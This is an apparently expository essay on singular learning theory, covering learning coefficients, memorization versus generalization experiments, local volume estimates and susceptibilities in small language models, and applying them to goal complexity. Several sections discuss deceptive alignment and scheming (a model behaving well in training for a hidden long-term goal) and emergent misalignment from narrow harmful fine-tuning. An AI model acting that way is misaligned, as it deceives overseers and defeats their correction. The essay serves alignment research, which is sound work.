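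Skalse argues that neural networks generalize because their parameter–function map strongly favors functions with short programs, so that random weights are exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. If he is right, the learning coefficient isn't needed to explain generalization. But another commenter points out that a standard result limits a complicated function's share of parameter space under any simple map, including the one for polynomials. The result doesn't explain why so many useful simple functions have large shares in neural networks but not in polynomial models.

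The best reply to Skalse comes from features of neural networks that his polynomials lack. Suppose three neurons in a layer are enough to compute some function, but the trained network has four. If the fourth neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values. If its incoming weights match the third neuron's, the two can split their combined outgoing weights in any proportion. A function that needs all four neurons leaves none of this freedom, so it tends to have a higher coefficient. Another commenter considers a network that computes a function made of straight pieces. When two neighboring pieces line up, the point where they join can slide along the line without changing the function, so straighter functions leave more weights free.

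Skalse agrees that low coefficients are almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks, but he maintains that this is an additional fact that does not follow from the free energy formula. Applying it to goals would require showing that a corner-seeking network leaves more neurons or joining points free than a cheese-seeking network of the same architecture.

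## What have comparisons of rival solutions found?

Researchers have compared rival solutions in networks that predict numbers, classify images or answer questions. In these networks too, two solutions can do well on the same training task and behave differently elsewhere, although they are not goals in the sense that reaching a cheese or a corner is.

### Memorizing tasks or learning to solve them

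Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers from examples. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs. A pair consists of an input x, which is a list of eight random numbers, and a label

y = t·x + noise.

The task t is a list of eight hidden coefficients that stays the same throughout the sequence. The network has to predict each label from the earlier pairs. Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks at random in advance, and every training sequence used one of them.

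One good solution is to memorize the M tasks and work out which of them fits the examples so far. It estimates t as a weighted average of the memorized tasks, in which task tₘ has a weight proportional to

exp(−4 · sum over earlier pairs of (y − tₘ·x)²).

The 4 comes from the amount of noise in the labels. With two tasks and one example, if the first task predicts the label exactly and the second is off by 1, the first gets about 98% of the weight.

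Another good solution is ridge regression, which doesn't use the list of tasks. It chooses the t that minimizes

sum over earlier pairs of (y − t·x)² + 0.125·‖t‖²,

where the last term favors small coefficients. Memorizing gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but fails on new ones. Ridge regression has a somewhat higher training loss and also works on new tasks. The difference in training loss shrinks as M grows.

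Carroll and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, M, from 1 to 32,768, and in one run they drew a new task for every sequence. They held the rest fixed, so each network had 2.65 million weights, started from the same initial values and trained for 150,000 steps. By the end of training, networks with up to 128 tasks behaved much like the memorizing solution, those with 182 or 256 were in between, and those with 362 or more were close to ridge regression.

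The networks with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then shifted toward memorization. The network with 16 tasks did best on new tasks after about 2,600 steps, and the one with 128 tasks after about 14,700. Both then got worse.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge regression by the trade-off in the free energy formula, since ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower learning coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could follow the same sequence with a simple misaligned solution in place of ridge regression. In the regression case, however, the simpler solution generalizes.

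The explanation predicts that memorizing should become more complex as M grows. Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. The estimates for the memorizing networks rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. For these transformers, memorizing a handful of tasks is therefore simpler than ridge regression, but memorizing dozens is more complex. So memorizing the tasks has no single complexity to compare with that of ridge regression, and the same may be true of a goal whose content depends on the training data.

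The evidence has some gaps. The value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks, and a network that passes near ridge regression on its way to memorizing 64 tasks may differ internally. The estimates for memorizing networks also stopped rising above 32 tasks, although there was more to memorize. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly approximated the memorizing solution. During training, the LLC jumped at about the time of the switch for some of the smaller values of M. For larger values there was no clear jump, perhaps because the LLC of all the networks was falling then for other reasons.

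The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are harder to explain this way. The formula implies that they should all eventually memorize, because memorization has the lower loss, but they kept using ridge regression throughout training. Smaller transformers stopped memorizing at slightly lower values of M, so a lack of capacity may be part of the reason. Carroll and colleagues leave the question open, but they also consider that the networks may have needed more training, may have lost the ability to reorganize, or may not follow the posterior in this respect.

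### From a complex solution to a simple one

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalizes. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study this in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, using small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p, as on a clock with p hours. They conclude that the memorizing solution has a higher learning coefficient than the generalizing one, so training moves from the higher coefficient to the lower.

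They derive formulas for the coefficient, which few people have managed for networks with nonlinear neurons. Each neuron in their network takes a weighted sum of 2p inputs, squares it, and sends the result to p outputs. It therefore has 3p weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions remain in which the network's function can change. If the K neurons are all different and K is not too large, the coefficient is normally

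λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

In arithmetic modulo 7, each neuron adds 10 to the coefficient. Under further conditions, the same formula gives the coefficient of a solution that needs fewer distinct neurons, using that smaller number of neurons. This supports the reply to Skalse that functions which need fewer neurons tend to have lower coefficients, at least in these networks.

Cullen and colleagues' comparison of the two solutions relies on an approximation for the memorizing stage, in which the first layer barely changes while the second layer fits the data. They also estimated the LLC during training, using only the training data, and found that it tracked the onset of generalization.

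A lower coefficient explains why the posterior favors the generalizing solution when both solutions fit the training data about equally well, but not why memorization comes first. Cullen and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Because the dataset stays the same size throughout training, they don't equate the number of training steps with the number of samples in the free energy formula, and they attribute the timing of the switch to the optimization process. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that their trade-off doesn't cover switches to a simpler solution, though the lower-order terms of the formula might.

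An alignment argument based only on the learning coefficient would correctly predict the end of grokking but not the long memorizing stage. In the regression experiment with 64 tasks, it would correctly predict the middle of training but not the end.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, by Scherlis and Belrose, compares networks by volume instead of by the exponent that sets how fast the volume shrinks. Engineers draw a network's initial weights at random from a distribution μ. Scherlis and Belrose ask how likely such a draw is to land near a given trained network and behave like it.

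To define "near", they move in a straight line from the trained weights w* until the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions, averaged over a set of inputs, reaches a cutoff ε, usually 0.01. Doing this in every direction marks out a region S, and the local volume μ(S) is the probability that a random draw falls in S. This is a version of the behavioral loss with a fixed tolerance.

For Pythia-31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. This is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. One possible reason is that the random distribution gives very little probability to weights that have grown large in training. Another is that the method tends to underestimate the volume.

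The underestimate comes from how the method samples directions. In a space with N dimensions, a direction in which the region extends to radius r contributes to the volume in proportion to r^N. With 3.4 million weights, doubling the radius in one direction multiplies its contribution by 2^3,400,000. A few very long directions can therefore make up nearly all the volume, and a random sample will usually miss them. To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions that seem flat, using gradient information that the training algorithm already collects. This raised the estimates considerably. An estimate can be far too low but is very unlikely to be much too high.

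Scherlis and Belrose tested the measure on two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally on small photographs. For the other, "poisoned" network, they added a term to the loss that encouraged bad performance on a separate set of images. Both networks fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one did worse on new images. It also had the smaller local volume at the end of training, as measured on 1,024 test images outside the poison set, whether or not the method favored flat directions. They found the same on clean training images, where the two networks' behavior was indistinguishable.

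The last result suggests that networks whose goals agree throughout training, such as a corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker, might have different local volumes even when measured only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. But you couldn't tell from the volumes which network was which.

The experiment is weaker evidence that training prefers solutions that generalize. The poisoned network had to learn the ordinary images and also how to fail on the others, so we would expect its weights to contain more information. It also had the larger volume for roughly the first 30,000 steps before the ranking reversed, which Scherlis and Belrose attribute to the extra term slowing its learning. Both estimates are effectively lower bounds, so the true volumes could in principle have the opposite order.

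Even exact volumes would not settle which solution training finds. For two regions A and B, the log-odds split into two parts:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ(A)/μ(B)] + log [g(A)/g(B)],

where g is the average factor by which training raises the probability of points in a region. Scherlis and Belrose propose that the volume term is usually the larger one when both regions have low training loss. The poisoned network can't test this, because it had a different training loss. They also hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular signal triggers) or scheming, but the experiment included neither.

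### Narrow and general misalignment

Research on language models offers a comparison closer to concerns about alignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a language model misaligned in general. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice might give malicious answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Experts surveyed beforehand had not expected this.

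The training examples are consistent with both a narrow solution, "give bad medical advice", and a general one, "be harmful". In later work, members of the same team compared the two. Ordinary training produced the general solution. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. They found that the general solution reached a lower loss for a weight change of the same size, and that its loss increased less when they perturbed it.

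Both solutions are changes to the same starting weights w₀. If δ is the change that produces one of them, the loss at size r is

L(w₀ + r·δ/‖δ‖),

where ‖δ‖ is the norm of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One can plot this for the narrow change and for the general change and see which curve is lower. Behavior determines which concept each change stands for, since the narrow model gives bad answers only on one subject. The comparison therefore takes place in weight space and concerns two concepts, but it involves no volumes and no limit of small tolerances, so it needs no learning coefficient.

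There is still a connection to the posterior. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution around w₀ with standard deviation s in each direction. Its density at w₀ + δ adds

‖δ‖² / (2s²)

to the free energy, apart from a constant that is the same for both solutions. This is the same kind of constant term that delayed the switch from the pentagon to the hexagon, so a solution with a smaller norm has a head start that a lower learning coefficient can overcome only with enough data.

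A short distance from w₀ also means simplicity relative to what the model has already learned. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about malicious people before this training begins, so it may need only a small change to imitate one. This is roughly what one would expect from Carlsmith's picture of a goal as a pointer to an existing concept. The result shows that a general lesson can be easier to learn than a narrow one that fits the same data. But the training examples were themselves harmful, so the result doesn't show that training on good examples favors a bad goal.

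### When the measures disagree

The learning coefficient, the volume at a fixed tolerance and the norm can rank the same two solutions differently. For example, suppose a model with a single weight w has one solution at w = 3, where the loss is 10,000·(w − 3)⁴ nearby, and another at w = −1, where the loss is (w + 1)² nearby. Training starts at w = 0, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

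| Measure | Solution at w = 3 | Solution at w = −1 | Simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient | 1/4 | 1/2 | w = 3 |
| Length of the interval with loss below 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.2 | w = −1 |
| Length of the interval with loss below 0.00000001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | w = 3 |
| Prior probability of that smaller interval | 0.000009 | 0.00005 | w = −1 |
| Distance from the start | 3 | 1 | w = −1 |

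The fourth power gives the solution at w = 3 a lower learning coefficient, but the factor of 10,000 makes its interval narrow at ordinary tolerances. The two intervals are equally long at a tolerance of 0.0001, and below that the one at w = 3 is longer. But the prior density is about 55 times as high at w = −1, so when the prior is included, the ranking by volume agrees with the learning coefficient only at tolerances below about 10^−11. The relevant tolerance in the free energy is roughly 1/n, so a learner would need on the order of a hundred billion samples before it favored the solution with the lower coefficient.

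Scherlis and Belrose found a case like this in real networks, where the volumes differ but the exponents are apparently the same. When they varied the cutoff between 0.00001 and 0.01, the estimated volumes of their image classifiers shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), as expected for a regular model. With the same exponent for both networks, the ratio of their volumes is constant over that range, and the learning coefficient would not distinguish them. Yet other researchers generally find LLCs far below N/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their result differs because they use KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because their random distribution limits how far flat directions can extend.

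The sampling method could also produce this exponent by itself. In the two-feature model from earlier, the behavioral loss near the proxy is a⁴ + (b − 1)², and the true area shrinks as ε^(3/4). But a randomly chosen line through the proxy solution almost always changes b as well as a, so for small ε its length within the region shrinks as ε^(1/2). An area computed from any fixed set of such lines then shrinks as ε, as it would for a regular model. The sample misses the directions that make the proxy simpler, because they lie in a range around the a-axis that narrows as ε shrinks.

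Robustness to random perturbations is a fourth way to compare solutions, and it can differ even when the learning coefficient and volume are the same. For example, the losses u² + 100v² and 10u² + 10v² both have a learning coefficient of 1, and their low-loss regions have the same area at any tolerance. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each weight raises the first loss by 101s² on average, but the second by only 20s². This increase is sensitive to the steepest directions, whereas volume depends on the product of the widths in all directions.

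Rescaling a neuron's weights without changing what it computes changes the norm but not the learning coefficient, so comparisons by norm should use the smallest-norm version of each solution. The norm of a change to an existing model also depends on the starting point, so the general form of misalignment could be the easier one to learn for one language model and the harder one for another.

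## Can a goal's complexity be separated from that of the rest of the network?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger assumes that the models he compares share a world model and a planner, so their complexities differ only by the complexity of their goals. This works for code length if each piece has its own lines of code. A learning coefficient depends on a loss that involves all the weights together, and it splits into a separate term for each piece only if the loss has the right form.

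### When coefficients add

Suppose that the weights fall into two groups, u and v, and that the excess loss near a solution is f(u) + g(v), where both functions are zero at the solution and never negative. If the prior treats the two groups independently, the integral that gives the free energy is a product:

∫∫ e^(−n(f(u) + g(v))) φ₁(u) φ₂(v) du dv = [∫ e^(−n·f(u)) φ₁(u) du] · [∫ e^(−n·g(v)) φ₂(v) dv].

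Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The first factor contributes λ_f log n − (m_f − 1) log log n, and the second contributes the same expression for g. Therefore

λ = λ_f + λ_g and m = m_f + m_g − 1.

Lin (2010) proves a general version in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. Hubinger's subtraction is valid with such a loss, because if two networks have the same f for their world model and planner, their coefficients differ only by the difference in g.

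The loss does not have to be exactly a sum, because Lin also shows that two losses have the same coefficient if each is at most a constant multiple of the other. For the earlier model, which outputs a²x₁ + b·x₂, the behavioral loss is X² + 2ρXY + Y², where X = a² − a₀², Y = b − b₀, and ρ is the correlation between the two features. This loss lies between (1 − |ρ|)(X² + Y²) and (1 + |ρ|)(X² + Y²), so the contributions of a and b to the coefficient add for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. The total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 at the intended solution and 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 at the proxy. At a correlation of 1, as in training, the lower bound becomes zero and the argument fails.

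### When one part can make up for another

The training loss is (a² + b − 1)². To restrict the coefficient to a, we hold b at its trained value and vary only a. At the intended solution, b = 0 and the loss becomes (a² − 1)², which is quadratic near a = 1. At the proxy, b = 1 and the loss becomes a⁴.

| Coefficient of the training loss | Intended solution | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Only a varies | 1/2 | 1/4 |
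| Only b varies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 3/4 |
| Both vary | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The sums are too high because a change in b can compensate for a change in a. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a can move only about 0.005 from the intended solution if b is fixed, and b can move only 0.01 if a is fixed. If both move, they can reach a = 1.1 and b = −0.21 with zero loss. Ji and colleagues use a loss of the same form, (y + x²)², to warn that freezing some weights can make the remaining ones look more degenerate than the full model.

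The sums in the table equal the behavioral coefficients for independent features, because freezing one weight leaves either X² or Y², and the behavioral loss for independent features is X² + Y². In this model, one could therefore conclude that the proxy is simpler by adding up restricted coefficients, using only training data. This follows from the algebra of the example and is not a published method. It also depends on treating a and b as the parts, since a change of coordinates preserves the full coefficient but not the restricted ones. If we describe the same model by a and u = a² + b − 1, the loss is u², and the restricted coefficients are 0 and 1/2 at both solutions.

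The sum can also be too low. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs a + b − ab, with both weights trained to 1. The output stays at 1 unless both weights are set to zero. The squared error is (a − 1)²(b − 1)², so if one weight stays at 1, the other can take any value. Both restricted coefficients are therefore 0, but the full coefficient is 1/2. The maze agent seemed to have ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 grids that Mini and colleagues found. In such a network, a component could have a low restricted coefficient because another component performs the same function.

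The separation is less clear in real networks. Ji and colleagues prove that when the loss is quadratic, the estimated coefficient of a group of components is at most the sum of its members' estimates. They tested this on the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B, the parts of the transformer layer that carry information between positions in a text. The estimate for the group was 5.8% below the sum.

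This looks almost additive, but removing all eight heads at once changed the predictions far more than the sum of the changes from removing each one. The size of the gap also depends on how tightly the sampling method holds the weights near their trained values. For the loss (u + v)², in which either weight can fully make up for the other, their formula gives a relative gap of

t / (1 + 2t),

where t measures how strongly the loss constrains each weight compared with the pull toward the start. The gap approaches 50% when t is large, but it is only 5.8% when t is about 0.066. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the parts have separate costs.

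### Comparing whole networks, fine-tuning and freezing

If the complexities of a network's parts do not add, one can still subtract one complete network's coefficient from another's. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a gridworld. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and later to go straight to the cheese. The estimated coefficient rose quickly at each transition, while the regret fell.

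By this measure, the cheese-seeking agent is more complex than the corner-seeking agent it developed from. But it also has to locate the cheese and choose its moves accordingly, which the corner-seeking agent did not do. The difference in complexity includes whatever these abilities add, as well as anything the goal adds. This difference may also be small compared with the error in the estimates. If two networks each had an estimate of 1,000 with an independent error of 10, the error in the difference would be about 14, which could easily hide a goal's contribution of a few units.

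Fine-tuning a network toward a new goal and comparing its coefficient before and after should give a cleaner comparison. If most of the world model and planner stay intact, their contributions to the coefficient roughly cancel. Whatever the two goals have in common also cancels, so the result is only the difference in complexity between them. The network may also keep remnants of the old goal. Hubinger expects a pointer to replace cruder proxies gradually, as a new circuit develops alongside them and takes over the choice of actions. A network in the middle of this change would contain both the pointer and the proxies.

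A fine-tuned network is also unlikely to be at a minimum of the original loss, which the estimation method assumes. Ji and colleagues work out what happens for the loss ½(u − b)² if sampling starts at u = 0 instead of at the minimum. With a weak pull toward the start, the estimate is about

½ − s·b²/2,

where s is the weight that the sampling method gives to the loss. At s = 10,000 it becomes negative as soon as the start is more than 0.01 from the minimum, even though a true coefficient cannot be negative. Measuring each network's divergence from its own outputs avoids this, but then the two coefficients refer to different losses. The earlier comparison of narrow and general misalignment is the closest experiment of this kind, but it did not estimate learning coefficients.

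The remaining option is to freeze all the weights outside the component that seems to hold the goal and estimate the coefficient for that component alone. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* applies this method to the attention heads of a small language model. Heads that followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets, ended training with lower coefficients than heads that had memorized many common word sequences. This suggests that the restricted coefficient reflects the complexity of what a component does, although according to the paper, the order of the estimates is more reliable than their values.

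For a goal, however, the method ignores how the frozen weights could compensate for changes to the component, and it counts every use of the component. A network might use the same cheese detector to predict its next observation and to choose where to go. The detector's coefficient would then reflect the precision that both uses require, so it would not measure the complexity of the goal alone.

Changing the data may help separate the uses. In the same language model, two heads that continued repeated sequences had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary training text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Separating a goal from prediction this way would require inputs on which only one of them depends on the detector.

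### What a goal adds to a network that already predicts

Carlsmith's relevant cost in *Scheming AIs* (2023), that of turning an existing concept into a goal, is not a learning coefficient, but one can define a counterpart that is built from learning coefficients. Let K₀ measure how far a network's predictions depart from those of the trained network, and let G measure how far its choices depart from those its goal requires. Then

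marginal cost of the goal = λ(K₀ + G) − λ(K₀),

with both coefficients computed at the same trained weights. Since G is never negative, K₀ + G is at least as large as K₀ everywhere. Lin cites a result of Watanabe's that a larger loss never has a smaller coefficient, so the marginal cost cannot be negative.

Geometrically, a goal's marginal complexity describes how the ratio of two volumes shrinks with the tolerance ε. Among nearby weights with K₀ below ε, the share with K₀ + G also below ε shrinks as ε raised to the marginal complexity, apart from logarithmic factors. If the marginal complexity is 1/2, each halving of ε reduces the share by about 29%. If it is 0, the share does not shrink as a power of ε, which happens, for example, when preserving the predictions already preserves everything the goal depends on.

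The definition requires choosing what counts as prediction. For a language model, K₀ could be based on predicting ordinary text. A mouse trained only on rewards has no prediction task, so someone would have to decide which facts about the maze belong to its world model.

### A pointer to a concept

Carlsmith doubts that pointing to a complicated concept adds more complexity than pointing to a simple one. A small model shows when the learning coefficient supports this doubt. Neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger gives this model, and the results below are inferences from it.

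Let a concept be a weighted sum of k independent inputs with weights θ₁, …, θₖ. The network uses the concept for prediction, so K₀ is the sum of (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², where the stars mark the trained values, which are not zero. Its coefficient is k/2. One more weight p passes the concept to the planner and should equal 1, so G is the sum of (pθᵢ − θᵢ*)². The combined loss is zero only at the trained weights and rises quadratically in all k + 1 directions. Its coefficient is (k + 1)/2, and the marginal cost of the goal is

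(k + 1)/2 − k/2 = 1/2,

however complicated the concept is. If the network instead stored a second copy of the concept for use as a goal, the marginal cost would be k/2. For a concept with 1,000 weights, the copy would cost 500 and the pointer 1/2.

The pointer adds little complexity only if prediction already constrains the concept. Ji and colleagues point out that the output loss need not constrain a decodable feature that later parts of the network do not use. If K₀ left all the θᵢ free, the goal would have to constrain them, and its marginal complexity would be k/2 even with a pointer. The restricted coefficient, found by freezing the concept and varying only p, would be 1/2 whether or not prediction constrained the concept. It therefore measures the goal's marginal complexity only when prediction has already fixed the concept.

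Suppose the planner receives p₁c₁ + … + p_N·c_N, a weighted sum of N concepts. To pursue the first concept, it needs p₁ = 1 and every other pointer weight equal to zero. If the concepts vary independently, prediction already fixes them, and the loss constrains every pointer weight, then the pointer weights add N/2 to the learning coefficient, whichever concept is the target. In Carlsmith's database picture, by contrast, a 50-bit address for the target concept would reduce the prior probability of a region by a factor of 2^50. This would add about 35 to the free energy regardless of the amount of data, and the learning coefficient would not include it.

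If two concepts always coincide in training, as the cheese and the corner do, the loss constrains only the sum of their pointer weights. The complexity the pointer adds falls by 1/2 and is the same whether the pointer refers to the cheese or the corner.

In Hubinger's account, once a deceptive model performs well in training for the sake of a long-term goal, it performs equally well whatever that goal is, so apart from regularization, training no longer changes the goal. Changing the weights that specify the goal then leaves the training loss the same. Those weights therefore add nothing to the loss's coefficient, however complicated the goal is, whereas the pointer weights of an aligned model do add to it.

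On this measure, a deceptive model would not need an especially simple goal such as maximizing hydrogen. But the weights that lead it from its goal to good behavior in training do affect the loss, so it would have an advantage only if these weights add less to the coefficient than the aligned model's pointer does. A behavioral loss that included situations where the model acts on its real goal would constrain the goal weights too.

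None of the experiments described so far measured the complexity that a goal adds to the rest of the network. Carlsmith offers his figure of at most 50 extra parameters as an aid to intuition. If each of those parameters were one quadratically constrained direction, the added complexity would be at most 25. To measure this added complexity, researchers would need a network in which they had identified both the concept and the pointer. They would also need estimates of two large coefficients accurate enough to reveal a difference of 25 or less.

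## How do susceptibilities connect data, behavior and parts of a network?

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how one part of a network, such as an attention head, responds to a change in the data, such as added computer code. It requires only samples taken with the original data. One could instead estimate the head's restricted learning coefficient with and without the added code and subtract, but, as with the complexity of a goal, the error in two large estimates could easily hide a small difference. The proposed quantity, the susceptibility, comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which its magnetization changes as an external field increases. Here the network's weights correspond to the material and the training data to the field.

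### A derivative that equals a covariance

An observable O(w) is any real-valued function of the weights, such as the loss on a chosen set of inputs. Suppose we replace a small share h of the training distribution q with data from another distribution q′:

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′.

The loss becomes L + h·ΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q. This changes the posterior, and with it the posterior average of the observable, ⟨O⟩_h. The susceptibility is the rate of that change, divided by n:

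χ = (1/n) · d⟨O⟩_h/dh at h = 0.

Apart from normalization, the new data multiply the posterior density at w by e^(−nh·ΔL(w)). If brackets without a subscript stand for averages over the original posterior, then

⟨O⟩_h = ⟨O·e^(−nh·ΔL)⟩ / ⟨e^(−nh·ΔL)⟩.

For small h, the exponential is approximately 1 − nh·ΔL. Keeping only the terms proportional to h gives

⟨O⟩_h ≈ ⟨O⟩ − nh·(⟨O·ΔL⟩ − ⟨O⟩⟨ΔL⟩),

and the expression in parentheses is the covariance of O and ΔL. Therefore

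χ = −Cov(O, ΔL).

Mixing in the new data shifts probability from weights that do worse than average on it to weights that do better. If weights with a high value of O tend to do worse, the average of O falls.

Suppose a single weight w has a normal posterior with mean 0 and variance s². If the observable is w itself and ΔL = c·w, the covariance is c·s² and the susceptibility χ is −c·s². When the training loss is kw²/2 and the prior is flat, s² is 1/(nk), so the average of w moves by nh·χ = −hc/k. The minimum of the new loss, kw²/2 + hcw, moves by the same amount. The same data therefore move a weight further when k is smaller, meaning that the training loss curves less steeply around its minimum.

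If the observable is w² instead, the susceptibility is zero, because w² and w are uncorrelated under this posterior. The average of w² still changes, by an amount proportional to h². With n = 1,000, s = 0.1, c = 2 and h = 0.01, the mean of w moves from 0 to −0.2 and the average of w² rises from 0.01 to 0.05. An observable with zero susceptibility can therefore shift under a change of ordinary size.

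### From a head's complexity to single tokens

For a component C, such as an attention head, Baker and colleagues use an observable that measures how far the training loss rises above its trained value when only the weights in C vary. Its average, multiplied by n, is the usual estimate of C's weight-restricted LLC. They therefore think of C's susceptibility as a kind of rate of change in its estimated complexity in response to a type of data.

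The correspondence is only approximate. Baker and colleagues derive it by letting the loss inside the observable shift along with the data, but the susceptibility they estimate keeps the original loss there. For example, suppose a component has one weight with training loss kw²/2, and the loss on the new data has its minimum at the same place but a higher curvature. The coefficient is 1/2 for every mixture of the original and new data. But the new data concentrate the weight more tightly around the minimum, so the average of the original loss falls and the susceptibility is negative.

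To trace a response to individual examples, one can let q′ consist of a single example. In a language model, this is a context x followed by a token y (a word or part of a word). If ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y|x, w) is the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov(O, ℓ_xy − L).

The susceptibility to any distribution q′ is the average of χ_xy over q′. This average is zero over the training distribution, so a value for one token only makes sense relative to the rest of the data. Baker and colleagues checked the averaging rule by estimating the susceptibilities to whole datasets directly. They had mixed in 10% of each dataset, so one set of values should have been ten times the other. The fitted slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96.

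A negative value means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely after x. One would expect this if the component helps to predict y, and Baker and colleagues say the component *expresses* the continuation. A positive value means that changes that raise the loss tend to make y more likely, and they then say the component *suppresses* the continuation.

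The values for many tokens and all components form a response matrix, with a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. *Structural inference* means looking for patterns in this matrix and treating them as evidence of structure in the network.

Baker and colleagues estimate the entries from the same noisy walks around the trained weights as the LLC. Each head requires one walk in which only that head's weights move, and all the heads share another in which every weight moves. The estimate is

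−avg_C[O·ΔL] + avg_C[O] · avg_all[ΔL],

where the subscripts say which walk the average comes from. If both averages of ΔL came from the head's own walk, this would be an ordinary covariance. As it stands, a token whose loss rises steeply when all the weights move gets a positive contribution for every head at once.

### Telling groups of heads apart

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the small language model whose attention heads had different restricted coefficients. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads, and earlier work had established what several of the heads do. Five heads form an *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. For example, if "the cat" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "cat" after the next "the". Most of the other heads in the second layer predict common word sequences.

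Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text, including code, legal opinions and corporate emails. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's response matrix to find the directions along which its rows vary most. The leading direction explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly the same for all heads. Its values were positive for word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences, and negative for spaces and the beginnings of words. They interpret this as the model having learned to divide text into words. The pattern could partly reflect the term that all heads share in the estimate, since the tokens with positive values are often easy to predict, and disturbing the weights would tend to raise the loss on them.

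The next direction explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the known groups of heads. All five heads of the induction circuit had positive loadings, and all the others had negative ones. In the data, this direction contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The induction circuit thus tends to express repeated sequences and suppress word endings, while the other heads do the opposite. The same separation appeared in all four copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. A third direction was related to brackets and distinguished three heads known to match them, though less clearly.

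This is good evidence that susceptibilities carry information about what heads do, because the heads were classified by other methods. It is less clear what susceptibilities measure. For the heads and datasets that Baker and colleagues plotted, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when they removed the head. They take this to show that the signal is not redundant. But removing a head is a standard way to find out what it does, so the words "express" and "suppress" shouldn't be taken to predict what happens when the head is removed.

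Susceptibilities also depend on a token's context. One head had positive values for "to" as an ordinary English word and negative values for "to" as part of a typesetting command. Another had different values for slashes in web addresses and slashes in phrases like "and/or".

### Development and larger models

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the same small model through training. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, so it can be treated as a point in 16 dimensions. The researchers plotted these points in two dimensions, using a method that tries to keep neighbors together. After 9,000 steps, tokens in repeated sequences were still mixed in with other tokens, but by 17,500 steps they had moved to one side. Other measurements had already shown that the induction circuit forms at about this time.

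The drawings also showed something new, a group of spaces that split off from the rest and later formed a fin. The more spaces come before a given space, the further out it lies on the fin. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed some way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they cannot yet explain how it works. Their tokenizer produces an unusually large number of separate spaces, which they say probably influenced the result.

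Different heads carried out induction in each of the four copies of the model, but the tokens fell into much the same arrangement. To help decide whether two networks use the same mechanism, one could therefore compare which data they group together, without first matching their parts.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced visual inspection with a clustering algorithm. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and linked each token to its nearest neighbors. The algorithm found 510 clusters, which are groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. The letters h, u, y, o and w share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

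Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by breaking each susceptibility vector into contributions from patterns in the data:

χ_xy = Σ s_m(xy)·χ_m − constant.

Here s_m(xy) depends only on the data and is the extent to which pattern m accounts for y following x, and χ_m is the model's response to that pattern. Two tokens can be neighbors because they follow their contexts for the same reasons, or because they differ only in a pattern that the model doesn't respond to.

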